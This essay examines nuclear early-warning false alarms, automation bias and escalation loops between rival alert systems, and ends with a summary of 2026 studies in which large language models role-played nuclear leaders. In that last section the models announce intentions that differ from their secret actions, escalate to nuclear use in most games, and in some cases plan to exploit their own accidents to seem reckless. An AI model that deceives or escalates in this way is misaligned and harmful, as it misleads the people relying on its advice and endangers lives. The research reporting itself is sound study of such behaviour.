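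The trend towards data fusion, in which software merges all the data into one consistent picture, worked against these repairs. Borning feared that it would leave people less time to check the computer. The false alerts of 1979 and 1980 suggest that it can also hide discrepancies, even from an officer with plenty of time. Officers caught both alerts because they could see that the computer's total didn't match the sensors, or that two command posts had different totals.

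### Petrov's alert

Borning could not find out whether the Soviet warning system had suffered similar failures. He suspected problems, because Soviet forces had taken more than two hours to shoot down a Korean airliner that strayed into their airspace in September 1983. Later that month the Soviet warning system produced a false alert, which became public only after the Cold War.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow when the warning satellites reported an American missile launch, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, but his was the first human assessment of the warning, and relations with Washington were very bad at the time.

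Petrov had less to go on than the American officers. He had only minutes, and Soviet radars could not yet have detected any missiles, so the lack of a radar detection was not evidence that the alert was false. He later told the journalist David Hoffman that he had doubted the new satellite system and thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, though he admitted that he had not been sure.

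So judgment can work without independent evidence. But Petrov's best argument was that the attack was small, and that argument would have been useless against a display like NORAD's in November 1979, which showed hundreds of missiles. His success only weakly supports a policy that would need every duty officer to guess correctly.

### What experiments show about automated advice

Two experiments support Horowitz's warning about automation bias. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) briefly showed more than 500 participants a series of aerial images marked as friend or enemy. The participants then had to classify one of the images from memory and decide whether to fire. A robot gave a random opinion, and they could change their answer. They were right about 70 per cent of the time at first, but only about half the time after hearing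 the robot. In most cases where it disagreed with them, they changed their answer.

These were volunteers in a game, and they could not look at the marked image again. Professionals did somewhat better when Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms for *Automation Bias in Mammography*. The radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

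The second result is awkward for Borning's position because the radiologists had the scan in front of them the whole time, and evidence and time were not enough to protect them. But a scan is open to interpretation, whereas a blank sensor display plainly contradicts a count of 200 missiles. People seem to need evidence that is easy to read and separate from the machine's advice, and a reason to look at it.

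### Waiting a day

Bruce Blair's proposal to withhold retaliation for 24 hours would give people far more time than any improvement in warning. After a day, people would know whether warheads had exploded without needing satellites or radar, so a false alert could not lead to a launch.

The hardest objection to the proposal comes from Borning's own article, where he doubted that command systems would work after an attack. A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere creates an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of up to 50,000 volts per metre that can disable electronics over a huge area. A 1962 test in the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, 800 miles away. Shielding the whole command system would cost too much, and no one could know how much of it would survive without a war. The system was unreliable even in peacetime. In a 1977 exercise, only 38 per cent of attempts to use the Pentagon's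 worldwide command network succeeded.

A defender of launch on warning could accept all of this and still argue that the president should send the order while the network works. Borning did not reply to this directly, but his article contains the parts of an answer. His doubts about the network apply most to plans for a limited or prolonged nuclear war, in which the president would need to receive damage reports, choose new targets and negotiate with the enemy. Simple retaliation requires much less communication. Borning wrote that the order itself is one bit, go or don't go, plus the codes that prove it genuine, and no information has to come back. The missiles could be on submarines, which would still be available the next day.

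This answer is good but incomplete. Borning called the long antennas that send orders to submarines inherently vulnerable, and someone with the authority to give the order would also have to survive. Over a day, people could try many times to send a short message by different routes, unless the attack had destroyed every route.

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, developed in the 1980s, was a different way to make retaliation likely without launching on warning. It was meant to work after nuclear explosions had cut off the leadership. The National Security Archive describes it as semi-automatic, with a few officers in a deep bunker able to release the launch orders. Such a system reduces the pressure to launch early, but Blair was uneasy that it relied so heavily on a few people and on automation.

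The submarines may also become less safe. Christopher Ford, a former senior US arms control official, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026) that neither Russia nor China can yet find American missile submarines at sea, but that AI might eventually help them do it. He adds that better detection could also expose Russian and Chinese submarines. If submarines became easier to find, Blair's delay would lose much of its appeal.

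### What a human in the loop secures

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not artificial intelligence, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Ford calls this "low-hanging fruit", since few leaders would want to hand that decision to a computer anyway. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later described a vaguer agreement between Donald Trump and Xi that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Voice of America, 2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*). No written statement from Trump and Xi's November talks contained such an agreement.

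The US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. A 2025 UN General Assembly resolution also called for human control over nuclear command, but such resolutions do not bind governments.

All of these commitments would rule out a machine that launches missiles by itself. But they cover who decides and set no standard for the evidence, so they would have changed nothing in June 1980, when people made every decision.

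The more practical dispute is about software that advises the person who decides. Ford thinks it could help a president who has only a few minutes. The president now chooses from a limited set of prepared attack plans. An AI system might quickly devise another plan that spares certain targets, and estimate how many civilians each option would kill. Ford compares this with what a president can do now in those minutes, not with an ideal discussion among experts. By that standard, the software might well be an improvement.

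Ford also describes how human approval can become a formality. According to press reports he could not verify, Israeli officers sometimes acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI program that generated targets in Gaza. The American Project Maven reportedly allows an operator to approve 80 targets an hour instead of 30, which leaves 45 seconds for each instead of two minutes. Ford would consider full automation for one purpose, destroying an enemy's remaining nuclear weapons once an all-out war has begun, though he concedes that this would hardly fit the Biden-Xi statement.

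Ford's best case for AI advice is about choosing a response, whereas Borning was mainly concerned with whether there was an attack at all. Advice on responses could leave less time to check whether an attack is real, because a president with more options to compare may spend the available minutes on them. Software could help with that check if it showed which sensors had detected nothing and where the reports disagreed. Officers in 1979 and 1980 had that information on their display boards, which is how they knew the missiles were not real.

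## How two warning systems can escalate together

Borning treated the warning systems and nuclear forces of the United States and the Soviet Union as a single interacting system because a mistake on one side can alarm the other. If a false warning led American bombers to prepare for takeoff, an American officer who doubted the warning could compare it with the sensors, but a Soviet officer who saw the bombers had no such check because the preparations were real.

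### One system instead of two

Borning took this view largely from Paul Bracken, a political scientist at Yale, who presented it in a 1983 book and again in *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of *Breakthrough*. Bracken argues that an ordinary army can lose one unit and keep fighting, but a nuclear force cannot safely ignore even one enemy submarine, because its missiles could destroy many of the force's bombers on the ground or kill the national leadership. Commanders therefore watch for every small threat and respond at once with steps planned in advance.

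A small fault can therefore have effects far away. Bracken wrote that if the June 1980 alert had lasted a little longer, nearly a hundred B-52s would have flown to positions over the Arctic. Officers would have woken the president and given him 14 minutes to leave the White House and choose a response.

Bracken argued that satellites and listening posts had extended this coupling to the other side's forces. In April 1978, for example, two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the American east coast. The Strategic Air Command raised the alert level at several bomber bases and moved aircraft to other airfields, partly to show Moscow that it had noticed. The Soviets apparently detected this, and the submarines soon returned to their usual positions. The two forces reacted to each other, but their reactions eased the tension. Coupling leads to escalation only if each side responds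 to an alert by raising its own.

### The alert loop

Borning feared a sequence in which a false alert leads one country to prepare its bombers and missiles. The other country detects the preparations but not the computer fault that caused them. As a precaution, it disperses its own bombers or sends more submarines to sea. The first country sees these moves, which it would also expect before an attack, and finds its original warning more credible. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, a disarmament group, adds that an accidental nuclear explosion could start the same sequence.

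The first step happened in June 1980. The alert reached submarines as well as bombers and missile crews, and Borning thought it quite possible that the Soviet Union observed some of the activity. Pentagon officials said they had seen no rise in Soviet readiness. But when reporters asked Thomas Ross, an assistant secretary of defence, about the danger of escalating responses, he replied, "I'm going to duck that question." At a later press conference another assistant secretary, Gerald Dinneen, could not rule out a future false alert causing a chain reaction. These answers are weak evidence for the loop because officials rarely promise that something can never happen, and the lack of any observed rise in Soviet readiness counts against it.

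According to the National Security Archive, reports of the false alert of November 1979 alarmed Soviet leaders, who responded with a letter to Washington complaining about the "extreme danger" of false warnings. Unredacted's *False warning of a nuclear missile attack on the United States* (2012) recounts that Pentagon officials considered the letter a polemical ploy. Their suspicion is worrying because a government that dismisses a complaint as propaganda might also dismiss an assurance that an alert was only precautionary.

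Timing is a problem for the simplest version of the loop. American officers recognised the faults of 1979 and 1980 within minutes, whereas dispersing a bomber force takes much longer, so a single false alert in a calm period would probably be over before the loop had gone round once. Soviet bombers on alert could also make an attack seem more likely, but they could not confirm one by making missiles appear on American radar. The danger is greater if both forces are already on the move when the false alert arrives.

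### The precedents of 1914 and 1956

Both writers compare the loop to the outbreak of the First World War. Bracken argues that the decision to mobilise, rather than the assassination in Sarajevo, set off the European armies' interlocking alerts, through thousands of orders that provoked further orders elsewhere. He compares the alerts to ratchets, which could move Europe towards war but not back. The armies did what their planners had designed them to do, without any malfunction.

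The comparison has limits. The governments of 1914 had aims they were willing to fight for, and historians still disagree about how far the mobilisation plans forced them into war. Nuclear alerts have also been scaled back without war. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Strategic Air Command went to its highest alert of the Cold War, one step below war, and stood down within weeks.

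Bracken's second case, which Borning retells, is closer to a warning failure. On 5 November 1956 Britain and France were attacking Egypt over the Suez Canal, and Soviet troops were crushing the Hungarian uprising. Moscow had issued a strong warning to London and Paris. That night four alarming reports reached American commanders:

| Report | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Unidentified jets over Turkey | A flock of swans on radar |
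| 100 Soviet MiG-15 fighters over Syria | A much smaller escort for the Syrian president, returning from Moscow |
| A British Canberra bomber shot down over Syria | Mechanical trouble, according to Bracken |
| A Soviet fleet passing through the Dardanelles | A long-scheduled exercise |

The reports seemed to support one another. Only the MiGs could reach a Canberra at its usual height, so the loss of the bomber made the report of the MiGs more believable. General Andrew Goodpaster, an aide to President Eisenhower, reportedly feared that the events might trigger the NATO operations plan, which called for an all-out nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Bracken concedes that the White House's reaction is not fully known, so it is hard to say how great the danger was.

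Better sensors would have identified the swans but solved only part of the problem, because a fleet really was moving and a bomber really had come down. The mistake was to treat unrelated events as parts of one plan because they happened on the same night. Bracken expected such coincidences to become more common as warning systems covered more of the world.

### Why a crisis is different

Bracken agreed with Borning that the combined system could absorb isolated errors in calm periods, and noted that NORAD and other commands had safely handled about 1,500 false alarms from 1979 to 1982.

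The same system could become unstable if each side began to answer the other's alerts more strongly. If each answer is half as strong as the alert that provoked it, the disturbance falls to about 3 per cent of its original size after five answers. If each answer is instead a fifth stronger, the disturbance grows to two and a half times its original size. Nobody has measured these ratios for real forces, but Borning and Bracken both give reasons to expect them to rise in a crisis. Officers are less willing to dismiss a warning, and going on alert removes some of the checks that normally slow a response. In June 1980, Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" even after officers had established that the data were wrong, and Borning expected much worse if the officers had suspected a real attack.

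This is why Borning ranked an isolated error below other dangers. In the 1987 article he wrote that a nuclear war caused by a single computer or operator error was probably "not a primary risk". In the shorter version he conceded more, calling it "not a significant risk". In both he wrote that the greatest risk came from a combination of events such as an international crisis, mutually reinforcing alerts, bad design, computer failure and human error.

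### How often two false alarms coincide

A calculation with invented figures shows why overlapping false alarms seem so unlikely in peacetime. Suppose two independent sensor systems each give one false alarm a year, and each alarm takes five minutes to resolve. The alarms overlap if the second starts within five minutes before or after the first, which is a ten-minute window in a year of 525,600 minutes. At that rate, an overlap would be expected about once every 53,000 years.

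Now suppose that in a tense period each system gives false alarms at a rate of ten a year, and officers need 20 minutes to resolve each one. Each side has ten times as many alarms and the window is four times as long, so overlaps are 10 × 10 × 4 = 400 times more frequent, or about one in 130 years of such tension. Since a crisis lasts weeks, a defender of the warning systems could reasonably accept this risk if the alarms were independent.

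As at Browns Ferry, a shared cause makes the calculation invalid. If 1 in 100 of the first system's alarms has a cause that also triggers the second system, then at the original rate of one alarm a year, alarms overlap once a century, about 500 times as often as they would by chance. A crisis can be a shared cause because it increases activity on both sides at once. In the alert loop, one alarm can also contribute to another, because the response to the first helps to produce the next.

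### Perrow and Bereanu

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a general explanation of such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984), and Borning applied it to nuclear command in a footnote. Perrow wrote about systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Small failures in these systems can interact in ways that neither designers nor operators foresee, and one step follows another quickly, with little slack in which to stop. He called the resulting accidents "normal" because they come from the way the system is built, even if they happen rarely.

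At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. Operators misread the reactor's condition and cut back the emergency cooling. Perrow thought such systems had to be managed in contradictory ways. Handling unexpected interactions requires people on the spot who can improvise, but tight coupling requires central control and fixed procedures. A nuclear command faces the same conflict, because a duty officer needs freedom to question a warning, but the bombers need to leave before the missiles arrive.

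Bernard Bereanu, a mathematician in Bucharest, tried to express the danger as a probability in *Self-Activation of the World Nuclear Weapons System* (1983). In his model, an arms race turns two hostile arsenals into a single stockpile that can activate itself at random. The model combines changes in the weapons with the unpredictable behaviour of complex warning software. Faster missiles, or missiles closer to their targets, can make self-activation far more likely. Under certain conditions, self-activation eventually happens with probability 1. Bereanu also proposed a way to minimise the risk through arms reductions.

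A probability of 1 need not be as alarming as it sounds, because any constant yearly risk, however small, leads to it if the risk continues for ever. With a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through 50 years without a war is about 95 per cent. The result no longer follows if the risk falls fast enough. A risk that starts at 1 per cent in the first decade and halves every decade adds up to only about 2 per cent over all time. Bereanu's result is therefore an argument against letting the arms race continue unchanged, but it doesn't show when a war would happen.

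Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, estimated from NORAD's false-alarm data that under launch on warning, a lengthy crisis would have about a 50 per cent chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. Hart and Goldwater counted four higher-level conferences in 18 months. If such conferences occurred at random at that rate, the chance of at least one would reach 50 per cent in a crisis lasting about three months. But officers resolved all four without a launch, so the 1986 estimate depends heavily on how many such alarms would have led to a launch under launch on warning.

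### What the historical record shows

The best evidence for dangerous combinations comes from Scott Sagan's archival work. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he tested Perrow's theory against the more hopeful view that good training and backup systems can make hazardous organisations extremely reliable. He found more support for Perrow than he had expected, much of it from the Cuban missile crisis.

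On 25 October 1962 a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin the alarm was wired wrongly and gave the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Three days later operators at a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile on its way from Cuba to Florida, but the predicted time of impact passed without an explosion. The operators had been running a test tape of such a launch when a real satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two.

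Borning ranked these combinations of crisis, faulty equipment and human error first. However, both incidents stayed within the American system, and nobody has shown that Soviet forces reacted to either. Sagan also wrote about June 1980, but *Nuclear weapons, AI and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that he did so without the documents declassified since.

Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983, is a better test of coupling between the two sides. It rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons about six weeks after Petrov's false alert. Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, noticed unusual activity but advised against raising the American alert level. In 1990 a presidential advisory board concluded that the danger had been serious and that American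 officers had acted correctly by instinct, without knowing how worried Soviet leaders were.

The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* reports that the board also examined VRYAN, a Soviet computer program created in 1979 to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Soviet leaders were therefore using computers to judge American intentions as well as to detect missiles. Other historians doubt that Soviet leaders came close to war. Simon Miles, for example, argues that they knew Able Archer was an exercise. Either way, one side raised its readiness after seeing what the other was doing, and the escalation stopped because the other side did not raise its own readiness in response.

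The Norwegian rocket incident of 25 January 1995 is a less complete test of the theory, because Russia's relations with Washington were good and American forces made no move that could have seemed to confirm the Russian warning. Russian radar operators detected a rocket launched to study the northern lights, and at first it resembled a missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. The warning reportedly went as far as President Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase was activated, before the rocket's path showed it was no threat. Specialists disagree about how seriously Russian officers took the warning.

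Defenders of the warning systems can say that no false alert has ever set off a spiral of escalation. In a 1980 memorandum reported by Time, Harold Brown told President Carter that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer data. The peacetime record partly supports him. If 1,500 similar alarms passed without a spiral, the chance that any one alarm would start one is probably below 1 in 500. But if only five serious false alerts had happened during crises, and all five had ended harmlessly, the chance could plausibly still be as high as 45 per cent per alert. The record is good evidence about calm periods, when Borning agreed that the risk was low, but much weaker evidence about crises.

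### AI models in a simulated crisis

Kenneth Payne of King's College London simulated nuclear crises in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by having three large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games with 329 turns in total. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They could choose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

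At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear strikes. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and won none, but when there was a deadline it escalated sharply and won 75 per cent.

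The 95 per cent figure is a share of simulated games, not of the models' decisions. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses it for threats, while Payne's statement on the same page uses it for tactical nuclear use. Both happened in 95 per cent of games. According to a forum critique, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, even the most aggressive model used nuclear weapons in at most 11 per cent of its actions.

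The main criticism concerns the rule for accidents. Any action at the nuclear level, including a threat, had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of moving one to three steps up the escalation ladder. The opponent saw only the result. All 46 accidents were escalations, and accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. The scoring also rewarded aggression, since the side that escalated more gained territory. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions, and newer models have since replaced the ones he tested.

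Other simulations have given less extreme results. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay ran more detailed scenarios, including a war over Taiwan, hundreds of times. Nuclear use usually stayed limited, and most conflicts ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining. Scenario design evidently has a large effect on how far the models escalate.

Payne's study bears only indirectly on coupled warning systems, because his game had no satellites, radars or false reports of missiles. The accident rule comes closest to Borning's problem, since one side sees a threatening move without knowing it was unintended. Some models planned to exploit their own accidents by letting the opponent think they were reckless. But the rule hides the cause from the opponent, so the game cannot show how often a real government would mistake an accident for an attack. A closer test would give both sides imperfect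 sensors, let them see each other's alert levels, and compare games with and without a false warning.

Payne told Axios, for *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but that militaries already use such models to advise people. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) also dismisses the idea that countries will let AI launch nuclear weapons. It argues that there is more danger in how opposing military AI systems could interact. Because each country keeps its capabilities secret, these systems may first interact in a real conflict.
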